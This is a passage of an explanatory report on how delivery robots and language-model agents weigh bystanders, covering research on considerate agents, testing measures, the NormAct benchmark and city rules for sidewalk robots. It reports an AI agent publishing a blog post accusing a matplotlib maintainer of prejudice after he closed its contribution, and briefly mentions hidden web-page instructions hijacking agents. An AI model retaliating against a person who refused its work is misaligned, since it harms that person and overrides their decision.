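The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough. The best argument for including bystanders even when nobody knows the right weight is that some inconsiderate behaviour gains the agent so little that almost any weight will prevent it. The route past the ladder is a harder case because the gain and the loss are close in size.

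An agent that puts a large weight on one person's welfare can burden someone else. In a second example, Alice loses 20 points whenever somebody tramples her garden. The agent walks round the flowers if its weight on Alice is 1, but at a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, and Bob, who had been taking the short cut, has to go the long way too.

Alamdari and colleagues also tried other ways of combining people's interests. An agent can maximise the outcome for whoever would be worst off, or it can count harm to others but take no credit for helping them. The second rule is close to what most people expect from a delivery robot, which has no duty to help strangers. But it compares each person's situation only with their situation at the start, so a robot that arrived on an already blocked pavement could leave it blocked without penalty.

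*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, a later paper by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), describes a version based on options, meaning things that others may want to do afterwards. The agent earns a bonus for each option it leaves available, multiplied by the probability that somebody will want it. A robot chef in a shared student kitchen would therefore clean up and leave some milk. The pavement robot would earn the bonus for leaving a way through, even if it did not know where the wheelchair user was going.

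The method has serious limits, most of which the 2021 paper acknowledges. The main version assumes that the agent finishes before anyone else acts, although people on a street act all the time. An agent that expects a penalty at the end may have a reason never to finish. Nobody has shown how to get realistic estimates of what strangers value, and one person's points may not be comparable with another's.

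*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), the newest work on this problem, measures what happens when a designer leaves bystanders out of the agent's objective. It uses empowerment, which is how much a person's actions affect what happens to her next. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to step forward, back, left or right, and each step takes her to a different place. Her empowerment is 2 bits, the information needed to tell four equally likely outcomes apart. If a robot blocks the way forward and to the left, both of those moves leave her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If the robot blocks all four moves, her empowerment falls to zero.

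Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, either by inferring the user's goal or by increasing the user's empowerment. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. Both extremes occurred when it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. In that condition, the assistant that inferred goals reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, and the one that increased the user's empowerment did so in 27%. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it.

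These percentages need careful interpretation because they compare the trained assistant with one that moves at random. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box in place because moving it would never help the user. A random assistant would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident, so the trained assistant's failure to help counted as a loss. For a delivery robot, the natural comparison is the same street without the robot.

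Yang and colleagues also tried giving the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight in the assistant's objective. They tested this in 110 layouts, and the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, and that the method may not scale to many bystanders because the assistant must know what each of them can do.

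### Treating bystanders as people the robot serves

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without being told what that reward is. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people, called principals, whose rewards the machine adds together. Applied to a robot on a street, this would make every bystander someone the robot works for.

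If an agent's objective includes bystanders' preferences, people have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose a robot learns how much room to leave by averaging what two residents demonstrate. One wants 60 centimetres and the other 100, so honest demonstrations give 80. If the second resident demonstrates 140, the average is 100, which is what she wanted. The first resident can respond by demonstrating less than 60. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows that this is hard to avoid. Loosely, any method of group decision either lets one person decide, allows only two outcomes, or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting what they want.

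Fickinger and colleagues avoid the theorem by having the machine learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. They prove that honesty is always people's best choice if they care enough about the direct results of their own actions relative to what the machine does later. Even below that level, strategic voting is rewarded less often. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that reward it falls from a third to a ninth when voters care equally about the direct results and the machine's later actions.

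Learning from ordinary walking has an advantage over surveys because people can't exaggerate their preferences as easily. Somebody who wanted robots to keep 140 centimetres away could say so in a survey with no effort, but to demonstrate it by walking she would have to keep that far from everyone, which would often mean stepping into the road.

However, the guarantee requires demanding conditions. In the researchers' simulation, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when she cared roughly 100 times as much about her own results as about the robot's. The method also assumes that the machine should serve everyone equally, which few companies would accept when only the customer pays.

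Later research has scaled up assistance games but hasn't settled this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of goals, but still with one human and one assistant. No method has clearly replaced any of these three proposals, and all three leave the designer to choose the weights.

### Adding up preferences or following norms

Because weights are hard to choose, preferences may be the wrong place to start. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the common view that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that a system serving several people should satisfy their combined preferences. Under the first principle, the coffee robot goes through the conversation if the customer is in a hurry. The second gives the sum of 15.3 seconds.

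The paper proposes instead that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly starts from what people consider appropriate in a situation. A delivery robot would then follow standards that people sharing the pavement could accept from a machine with its job.

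Such a standard would probably protect the wheelchair user. One way to find out what people could accept is to compare the strongest individual complaints. If robots may squeeze past the ladder, she loses 60 seconds. If they may not, the customer loses 20, so she has the stronger complaint. But no passer-by loses more than 3 seconds, so this test would also let the robot delay fifty of them, for a total of 150 seconds, to save one customer 20. That seems wrong, and it is a good reason not to abandon adding up losses entirely.

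Someone who favours adding could also reply that nobody knows before a trip whom the robot will block, and that the expected loss for each person who might be blocked is less than a second. This reply is convincing for a single trip but much less so for a resident who meets the robots every day.

Alamdari and colleagues (2024) argue instead that a well-aligned agent need not conform to social norms, and that norms are at most useful tools for promoting everyone's welfare. If they are right, a robot may break a norm whenever this does more good than harm. But the robot's estimate of the harm leaves out whatever its designers failed to measure, and people may have developed the norm because of those things. People also rely on norms to predict each other, so a robot that walked between two people talking whenever it estimated that this did more good than harm would be harder to live with than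 one that never did.

Another weakness of preferences, described in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), is that dealing with a system can change what people want. If satisfying preferences is the only test, a system that respects people can score no better than one that has taught them to want less. A company with robots on the pavement could reduce complaints either by making the robots give way or by waiting until people stopped expecting them to.

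Some norms are unjust, and others don't cover robots because nobody has needed a rule yet. A company can also decide for itself that reasonable people would accept its robots. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) tries to address this by examining what social conditions make it legitimate to combine people's views. Its design represents people's roles, organises deliberation among several AI agents, and records where each view came from. This is more informative than an average of people's views, but if an AI agent represents the wheelchair user, somebody still has to ask her whether it got her view right.

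### What developers tell their models about other people

Software agents based on language models raise the same questions, because they send messages, book rooms and change code for a user, and other people have to deal with the results. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such effects. It uses "principal" for a user whose goals or instructions the assistant should act on, and "non-user" for someone who doesn't operate the assistant but is still affected by it. A non-user is close to a bystander.

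Developers mostly handle these conflicts with written guidance rather than a formula. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to The Decoder, Claude's principals include Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. The document tells Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider, among other things, whether the people at risk have consented to it. A short list of absolute prohibitions covers catastrophic matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties. Outside those limits, the document leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment, and ordinary bystanders depend on that judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

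OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is built around a "chain of command" that settles whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may amplify. OpenAI also recommends clarifying questions, but the assistant would ask the user, who may not know or care what an outsider would mind.

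Neither company lets outsiders give its models orders. This restriction is necessary because otherwise anyone could take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page. Under Anthropic's text, Claude should treat instructions from people who are not principals as information. But the rule can be misapplied, because people with no authority over an agent may still be entitled to refuse what it does to them. For example, a pedestrian who has no say in where the coffee robot delivers can still tell it to stop pushing past her.

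### An agent that was refused

In February 2026, an AI agent met a refusal of this kind at matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent submitted a small performance improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the submission after seeing that an AI had written it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, accusing him of prejudice. Willison thought the agent was autonomous enough to have done this on its own, though its owner's instructions may have played a part.

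Programmers use the label "Good first issue" to set aside easy tasks for newcomers. An experienced maintainer could often finish such a task faster than she could explain it, but then no newcomer would learn from it. The label doesn't include this reason, and an agent whose objective is to get code accepted will probably treat it as an invitation. The maintainers had written elsewhere that they were not accepting AI contributions, and why. But few projects would write down the other rule, against publishing an attack on a volunteer who turns down your work, because it is so obvious.

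A weighted sum might not have prevented the submission, because the benefit of faster code is much easier to measure than the loss to an unknown newcomer. Deferral would have done better, since the agent could have checked the project's guidance or asked its owner first. A limit against publishing anything about a named person without the owner's approval would have been enough for the blog post. Such a limit barely hinders the agent, and it makes the owner responsible for any attack they approve.

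### Where the pavement comparison fails

None of the methods for estimating a penalty from detours would work for unwanted email. A pedestrian who sees a robot coming can step aside, and a camera can record her doing it. Someone who receives an unwanted email can't avoid it, because she has already been interrupted by the time she knows about it, and she leaves no path to observe. If she deletes the message, the agent can detect only that she hasn't replied, which could equally mean that she is busy, annoyed or still thinking.

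The agent may also know about the bystander only from the user. *TrustMI* (2026) lists such requests, including help with a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour, where the assistant has only the user's account of the other person. The coffee robot can at least see the window cleaner, but a software agent that hears only the tenant's side can't tell whether the neighbour is noisy or the tenant is unusually sensitive. It should therefore avoid stating the tenant's account as fact.

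A pavement also has room for only so many robots, but one agent can email 10,000 people in an afternoon. If each person takes 5 seconds to delete the message, together they lose nearly 14 hours. An agent that judges each email separately will count only 5 seconds, so the objective has to cover the whole campaign.

Some things are easier online, where an agent can wait for an answer without blocking anyone's way and many communities keep archives in which people state their rules and argue about them. Those archives are better evidence of what people think others ought to do than footage of how they walk.

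People affected by an agent's actions also need a way to contest them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but these people rarely got notice, a reference number for the agent's action or a way to challenge it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that the law for human agents, by contrast, covers the third party as well as the principal and the agent, because nobody could rely on an agent's word if the law always favoured principals. Considering third parties can therefore benefit users too, but this reasoning gives less protection to someone who never chose to deal with the agent.

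But the outsider is sometimes the stronger party. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could help people compare contract terms, coordinate complaints and resist companies that count on them to give up. If a designer gave every recipient's lost time equal weight, an agent might drop a justified complaint because the company's time spent answering it would be worth more than the refund. An agent writing to a landlord for a tenant should get the facts right, but it doesn't need to spare the landlord the work of replying.

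## Testing how a robot treats bystanders

A company can find out how its robots treat people only by testing them, whatever weights and limits it builds in. Before the first trial, it should decide which situations to test, what to measure, who will judge the results, and which results would stop the deployment. If it waits to see the results before deciding which ones would stop the deployment, it will be tempted to choose a standard the robots have already met.

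### Choosing the scenarios

Detailed guidance comes from Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, which grew out of a 2022 symposium. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that "the experience of agents around the robot is not degraded". They break this down into eight principles:

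- safety: do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings
- comfort: do not cause annoyance or stress
- legibility: move so that others can tell what the robot is about to do
- politeness: be considerate, for example by not cutting people off
- social competency: follow the local social, political and legal norms
- understanding other agents: predict what people will do and accommodate it
- proactivity: take the initiative when everyone is waiting for everyone else
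- contextual appropriateness: behave in a way that suits the culture, the place, the people and the task.

The first seven are aims the robot pursues while making its delivery, and the eighth determines how much each one matters. A hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one bringing the post, and a coffee delivery is closer in urgency to the post.

To make tests comparable, Francis and colleagues propose a "scenario card" that describes the space, the robot's task, what the people are doing, and what counts as success or failure. On their card for a head-on meeting, the robot fails if it hits the person or runs out of time. They advise against specifying people's behaviour too narrowly, since a real pedestrian may stop to answer her phone.

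The common scenarios listed include overtaking, blind corners, narrow doorways and crowds. None requires the robot to go around a conversation, a queue or someone at work, so the coffee company would have to write those scenario cards itself. It also needs a card for the wheelchair user and the ladder. It can run all the scenarios in a simulator first to rule out bad planners, then with volunteers on a closed site, and only then on a street.

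### Good scores when pedestrians do the yielding

Francis and colleagues suggest 19 standard measures that a computer can calculate. Most describe the robot's own trip, including whether the robot arrived, how long it took and how smoothly it moved. Several concern collisions or distance from people. Only one, aggregated time, covers how long other people take to reach their goals.

Suppose the coffee robot and a pedestrian are heading straight for each other. The robot keeps going, and she steps aside so that their centres are a metre apart when they pass. The robot reaches the customer without a collision, with a minimum distance of one metre. Both results would be the same if the robot had stepped aside instead. A fleet could therefore have a perfect success rate and a large minimum distance because pedestrians did all the yielding.

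Francis and colleagues advise companies to report a broad set of measures rather than rely on those two figures. They also advise stating any thresholds, showing the full spread of results as well as averages, and using validated surveys to judge social behaviour, though a survey alone won't show who moved.

Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, offer a way to calculate this. At each moment, they predict how close the two parties' centres would come if both kept their present speed and direction. They then calculate

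conflict = 1 − predicted gap ÷ combined radius,

with a minimum of zero. The combined radius is the robot's radius plus the person's, so the conflict is 1 if they are heading for a direct hit and 0 if they would just miss. Probst and colleagues give the conflict more weight as the meeting approaches, and ignore anything more than 12 seconds ahead. To find out who reduced it, they compare what happened with what would have happened if one party had kept its previous speed and direction.

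With the study's combined radius of one metre, the pedestrian and the robot start with a conflict of 1. If she turns enough to make the predicted gap 80 centimetres, the conflict falls to 0.2. If the robot then adds the last 20 centimetres, the conflict falls to 0. Without the weighting for time, her share of the avoiding is 80% and the robot's is 20%.

In a head-on meeting, a reasonable starting point is for the robot to do half of the avoiding. ORCA, a common collision-avoidance method, gives each party half of the change needed to avoid a collision, and Fang and colleagues adapted it so that their robot takes on more than half in some encounters. But the right share depends on the situation. A robot overtaking somebody should do all the avoiding, because the person can't see it coming. For this reason, Probst and colleagues warn against using their figure to judge anyone's behaviour.

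The measure also misses some of the burden on bystanders. A robot that drives exactly between two people whose centres are 1.5 metres apart passes 75 centimetres from each centre. If the robot is 55 centimetres wide and each person is 50, the combined radius is 52.5 centimetres, so the conflict is zero even though the robot has interrupted them. Somebody who saw the robot 20 seconds away and crossed the road would not count either. The company therefore needs several measures.

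| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Who changed course? | Each party's share of the avoiding, separately for head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters |
| By how much? | Sideways distance and seconds lost, compared with people walking the same stretch without a robot |
| How long was anyone blocked? | Seconds that a walker or wheelchair user spent almost stationary near the robot |
| Did anyone have to leave the pavement? | A count, including people who crossed the road early |
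| What did the robot interrupt? | A count of conversations, queues and work sites it cut through |

The company could define "almost stationary" using a threshold from the simulator *Habitat 3.0* (2023), which counts a robot as yielding if it slows below 0.1 metres per second within 1.5 metres of a person to avoid a collision. The company would apply this definition to the person instead of the robot. It should count only people who were moving beforehand, so that people already standing at a bus stop aren't recorded as yielding. Post-encroachment time is still useful for finding close calls, but it can't replace any of these measures.

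The results should list the longest delays separately, because an average can make them seem harmless. If 99 pedestrians lose one second each and a wheelchair user loses 60, the average delay is 1.6 seconds.

### When the usual side is the wrong score

Checking whether a robot follows local norms, for example by counting how often it passes people on the usual side, can be misleading, as a hallway experiment shows. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked up and down a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. They pretended to be factory inspectors and put stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot kept coming the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot, in varying order, and rated each one afterwards.

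All five used the same basic planner but differed in what their movements signalled. The table gives three results for each. "Warning" is the time from when the predicted gap reached 80 centimetres and stayed there to when the two were closest, so a longer warning means they settled how to pass each other earlier.

| What the robot signalled | Warning | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating, out of 9 |
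|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever passing side was emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

In 69% of encounters, the pair settled on the same side, which suggests that participants had a convention. The robot that signalled its destination ended up on that side 81% of the time, and the one that signalled nothing did so 76% of the time. The robot whose side was random broke the convention in 51% of its encounters, but it still gave people more warning than those two did, and people walked more smoothly around it.

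Goyal and colleagues write that participants rated the two most conventional robots lowest. This is clearly true of the robot that signalled its destination, but the robot that signalled nothing tied with the random-side robot on competence and did no worse on discomfort. So the ratings alone don't show that signalling a side early is better than signalling nothing. The evidence for that comes from how people moved.

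When a robot doesn't signal which side it will take, the person chooses, usually picking the customary side and doing most of the avoiding. A benchmark that gave a point for each pass on the usual side would therefore rank the destination robot above the random-side robot, by 81 points to 49, because of how the participants behaved.

The customary side may still matter. Some participants found the robot that chose sides at random "aimless", and the two best-rated robots adapted to the person's own choice, which often follows custom. A robot that signalled the customary side early might do even better, but the experiment did not test one. A company should therefore give a robot credit for choosing the local customary side only if it also did its share of the avoiding.

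The experiment is a limited guide to what would happen on a pavement. Goyal and colleagues chose the warning and avoidance measures after a survey question about the robot's intentions had shown no clear differences. The participants came from a university, and their average age was 22. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of the participants' walking speed, so it couldn't move aside quickly. This may partly explain why people did more than three-quarters of the avoiding even with the best version of the robot.

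### NormAct and unstated norms

The hallway robots had to follow one norm, and their designers knew which one. A planner built on a vision-language model may also have to notice that a norm applies. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven task types, and groups the tasks under five dimensions.

| Dimension | Task types |
|---|---|
| Public rules | Crossing a road, waiting in a queue |
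| Etiquette and interaction | Not interrupting, giving way, approaching someone before talking |
| Resource responsibility | Turning off taps, returning shared objects, washing used dishes |
| Privacy and ownership | Staying out of private rooms, respecting belongings |
| Social relationships | Giving priority to an elderly person |

In each scene, the model sees a picture and is told to do an ordinary task, such as collecting a toy bear from a pickup point where people are already queuing. The instruction leaves out the norm. The model replies with a list of actions. One program checks whether it got the bear, and another checks whether it went to the back of the queue first. Cutting in counts as a violation even if the model gets the bear, and the model gets no credit for saying that queues matter. Every scene has at least one solution that passes both checks.

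Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, with these combined results.

| What the models were told | Reached the goal and followed the norm | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| The task and a general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| The task and the specific rule | 50.6% | 63.8% |

When the models were given only the task, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached it by breaking the norm. A company that measured only completed deliveries would have counted all 779 as successes.

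The models did especially badly in queues. They followed the norm in 9.3% of trials without a reminder, and in only 32.0% when told not to cut in. Giving Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a bank of more than 150,000 raised its compliance across all tasks only from 21.6% to 24.5%. But describing the scene plainly, for example by saying that several people were already standing in line, raised it to 67.1% without stating any rule. The model's main difficulty seems to have been identifying which details mattered. Newer models may do this better, so the company should run the test on the model it plans to use.

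Failing this test is a good reason to keep a planner off the street, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the planner is safe there. The models chose actions such as "move to object" and did not have to steer, brake or cope with a dirty camera. Each scene lasted at most three rounds of planning, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their norms aren't culturally universal.

Some of the scoring rules would also work badly on a pavement. In the "giving way" task, somebody is near an object that the model has been told to fetch. The model complies if it speaks to that person before moving in, whatever it says, so a delivery robot that told a wheelchair user to move would pass. The model also complies if it never goes near the object, which means a robot that stood still would pass too. The combined score is the one to use because it guards against inaction by also requiring the model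 to complete the task. For example, when the models had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7% but lowered the combined score from 56.0% to 42.7%.

### Who should judge

Francis and colleagues regard ratings from people who were directly involved as the gold standard for social behaviour. Researchers often use students instead, especially robotics students, and people who are used to robots may judge them differently. Familiarity can also hide danger. Some symposium participants described robots that had a good record around their developers but then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned unconsciously to keep out of the way.

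A robot company's engineers should not be the test pedestrians, and its customers should not be the only judges. Most of the judges should be people who walk, work or use a wheelchair on the streets where the robots will drive, including some who have never encountered a robot. Long questionnaires give less reliable answers, so testers should ask people on the pavement only one or two questions, such as "Did the robot hold you up?", and include "I didn't notice it" among the possible answers.

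Ratings can also miss differences between robots. Goyal and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with 45 other people, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. These participants rated the three robots they met about the same, but the best robot gave them 2.35 seconds' warning, compared with 0.81 seconds from the one that didn't signal. Many pedestrians are equally distracted, so the company needs both their answers and a record of their movements. If film shows that people lost little time but they say the robot was rude, the company should look for a problem it didn't measure.

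### Testing encounters that rarely happen

An ordinary trial may include few encounters with the people who have most to lose. Suppose the company wants to know how often its robots fail wheelchair users, for example by blocking them or forcing them into the road. By the same rule as for collisions, after 300 independent encounters without a failure, the company could rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 encounters is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the fleet met five wheelchair users a day, that rate would mean a failure every 20 days on average.

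Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 trials as a rule of thumb for real robots. That may be enough to compare the average performance of two planners, but even if the robot never fails in 30 trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

If one encounter in 200 involves a wheelchair user, the company needs about 60,000 encounters to include 300 of them. A robot that meets 100 people a day would take 600 days. Ten robots could do it in two months, but the company would still be experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. If the true failure rate were 5%, about 15 wheelchair users would be blocked or forced into the road.

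The company should instead stage these encounters with disabled people it recruits and pays. They should help decide what counts as a failure, since they know better than an engineer how long a wait is tolerable or which kerb is dangerous. Someone must be ready to stop the robot at any moment.

Three hundred runs with the same few people would not be enough. Suppose the robot can't recognise a type of wheelchair that one user in ten has. With ten participants, there is a 35% chance that none of them has one, however many runs each person does. With 30 participants, the chance falls to about 4%. Thirty people doing ten runs each would therefore be much better than ten people doing 30. Goyal and colleagues paid participants $20 for a session of up to 40 minutes. At that rate, paying 30 people for two hours each would cost about $1,800, which is little for a company launching a fleet.

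The same applies to people with guide dogs, white canes or walking frames, and each group needs its own test runs. Participants who expect a robot will be more alert than people on their way to work, so the company should give some of them a second task during the test and keep watching for these encounters after the launch.

### Results that stop the deployment

A single serious event should be enough to stop the robots. For less serious events, the company should agree on a limit in advance with people who use the street.

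| Stage | Results that stop it |
|---|---|
| Simulator | The robot hits people who do not make way for it, or succeeds only by breaking norms |
| Closed site | The robot touches anyone, or fails a disabled participant by the standard they helped set |
| Street | The robot touches anyone or forces someone into the road, blocks people more often than the agreed limit, or leaves pedestrians to do most of the avoiding |

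For the last result, the company can set the standard that the robot does half of the avoiding when it meets someone head-on. If the robot is too slow for that, it can pull in and wait, or the company can keep it off narrow pavements.

A limit also has to allow for chance. Suppose the company and the residents agree that a robot may delay somebody by more than ten seconds in one encounter per 1,000. A robot that just meets this limit still has an 18% chance of causing at least one such delay in its first 200 encounters, so one isn't enough reason to stop the trial. Three in the first 200 would happen by chance in only about one in 900 such trials, so the company should stop if that happens. Injury reports to the city would come too late to give this warning.

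After a failure on the closed site, the company should fix the cause and begin the 300 runs again. If it ignored the failure and carried on, the 1% figure would no longer hold. It could plan from the start to allow one failure, but it would then need about 475 runs to rule out the same rate. A software update that changes how the robots move also requires new runs, because the earlier runs tested the old software.

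## Getting local permission and responding to refusal

Even a robot that passes every test needs permission to use the street. Bystanders such as window cleaners and wheelchair users can't each sign a consent form, so states, cities and councils decide on their behalf. Their decisions differ widely, and some of the people affected have refused to go along with them.

### What the written rules settle

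Many US states call small pavement robots personal delivery devices. Pennsylvania legalised these devices in 2020 and treats them as pedestrians. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that the law passed mostly on party lines, without the governor's signature, and that few people noticed. Delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx had pushed for such laws, while pedestrian and disability groups and the Teamsters union opposed them.

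*Sidewalk robots get legal rights as pedestrians* reported in 2021 that robots with pedestrian rights may weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) and travel at up to 12 miles an hour. Energy rises with weight and with the square of speed, so a robot at both limits would hit somebody with about 64 times the energy of a 35-kilogram robot travelling at four miles an hour.

Pennsylvania's transport department authorises each operator of delivery robots. For the first 180 days, a person must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight, according to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. After that, somebody can monitor it remotely. Cities have little authority over the robots. Philadelphia can ban them from specific places where they are a safety hazard, but it can't license operators or write general rules for them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported when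 the robots arrived in March.

Virginia also gives robots the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians. It requires operators to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. The robots must not block public rights-of-way, according to ARLnow.

Calling a robot a pedestrian helps settle where it may drive and which signals it must obey. It doesn't settle who should wait when a robot and a wheelchair user meet at a ladder, because pedestrians mostly work that out without the law. Japan's Road Traffic Act has applied pedestrian rules to small remotely operated robots since April 2023, but it also limits the robots to 6 km/h and requires them to give way to people on foot.

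Other governments have limited the number of robots or refused them. San Francisco's 2017 rules allowed only testing, at no more than 3 miles an hour, with at most three robots per company and nine in the whole city. Toronto's council banned robots from pavements and bike lanes in December 2021 after its accessibility advisory committee raised safety concerns, and Ottawa soon restricted them too, according to Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology*, by Kovacic, Marvin and While, describes how cities within California have tried prohibiting robots, permitting them and working with the companies. A resident's chance of keeping robots off her street therefore depends heavily on which level of government decides.

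### Turning a clause into a limit

A speed cap can go straight into a planner. Virginia's clause about blocking the right-of-way can't, because a planner needs to know how much space counts as blocked and for how long. An engineer might write

the robot must not leave less than 90 centimetres clear for more than 5 seconds.

On the 1.8-metre pavement, a robot 55 centimetres wide that stops against the wall leaves 1.25 metres, so it may wait there. Beside the window cleaner's ladder, it leaves only 65 centimetres. If the ladder takes up one metre of the pavement's length and the robot is 70 centimetres long, a robot moving at a metre per second occupies the narrow stretch for 1.7 seconds, which the rule allows. But if a dog sits down at the far end and the robot has to stop, it breaks the rule within seconds. So the planner must also check that the way out is clear before the robot enters.

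This rule is looser than a flat 90-centimetre limit, which would keep the robot away from the ladder altogether, but both are reasonable readings of the clause. Somebody also has to decide whether the robot may enter when a wheelchair user is ten metres away and would have to slow down. The clause doesn't protect the two people talking outside the shop, since a robot that drives between them blocks nobody's way. If lawmakers leave these choices open, the operator's engineers will make them.

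### Chicago's trial

Chicago decided to test delivery robots before writing permanent rules. In July 2022 the mayor, Lori Lightfoot, introduced an ordinance to let companies deliver food by robot under a two-year permit, in zones chosen by the city. The transport commissioner wanted to know whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). That was a good test because it covered inconvenience to bystanders as well as crashes.

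The council approved the trial that year. Coco Robotics received its licence in November 2024, and Serve Robotics launched in September 2025. By May 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026).

Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that the delivery robots covered nearly 30,000 miles of pavement in 2025, and that the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents. These included a robot that had to be recovered from a canal in July and three that people flipped over in December.

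Residents described injuries from the robots. Anthony Jonas needed stitches after he turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Caity Collins, who works at a Lincoln Park restaurant, told Jordan (2025), in *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*, that a robot had driven into the back of her leg. Government Technology also mentions a man, possibly Jonas, who needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot on his way to a bus. A Serve representative said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but the company later processed a claim for him.

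The permit requires companies to report injuries, but most of what bystanders put up with isn't an injury. At 3 miles an hour, robots take 10,000 hours to drive 30,000 miles. If they had made one person an hour stop or step off the kerb, they could have disrupted 10,000 people without adding to the list of safety incidents.

Josh Robertson was amused by the robots until he met one on a walk with his family and they "instinctively got out of its way", he told CBS News. He started a petition asking the city to pause the trial, publish data on safety and accessibility, hold a public hearing and set clear rules. The complaints submitted with the petition were mostly about obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. The petition had 2,500 signatures by 10 December 2025. That month the city added a category for robots to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints.

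Early in 2026 the companies tried to expand throughout Chicago's 1st Ward. Daniel La Spata, the alderman who represents the ward on the city council, announced that they could not, after a survey in which 83.7% of the residents who responded strongly disagreed with the plan. *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (WBEZ Chicago, 2026) reports that figure and puts the petition at about 3,700 signatures by 20 March.

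### Who answers a ward survey

People who are annoyed by robots are more likely to fill in a survey about them, so 83.7% is probably too high for the ward as a whole. Among the respondents, the odds of strong disagreement were 83.7 to 16.3, or about 5.1 to 1. Dividing those odds by how many times more likely opponents were to reply than everyone else gives the odds in the whole ward.

| How likely strong opponents were to respond, compared with everyone else | Share of the ward strongly opposed |
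|---|---|
| Equally likely | 84% |
| Twice as likely | 72% |
| Five times as likely | 51% |
| Ten times as likely | 34% |

For strong opponents to be a minority in the ward, they would have had to be more than five times as likely to respond as other residents. That is possible if only a few per cent of residents answered the survey, but much less likely if a third did. An alderman who publishes such a figure should therefore publish the response rate with it. La Spata could also have surveyed a few hundred randomly chosen households and followed up with those that did not reply.

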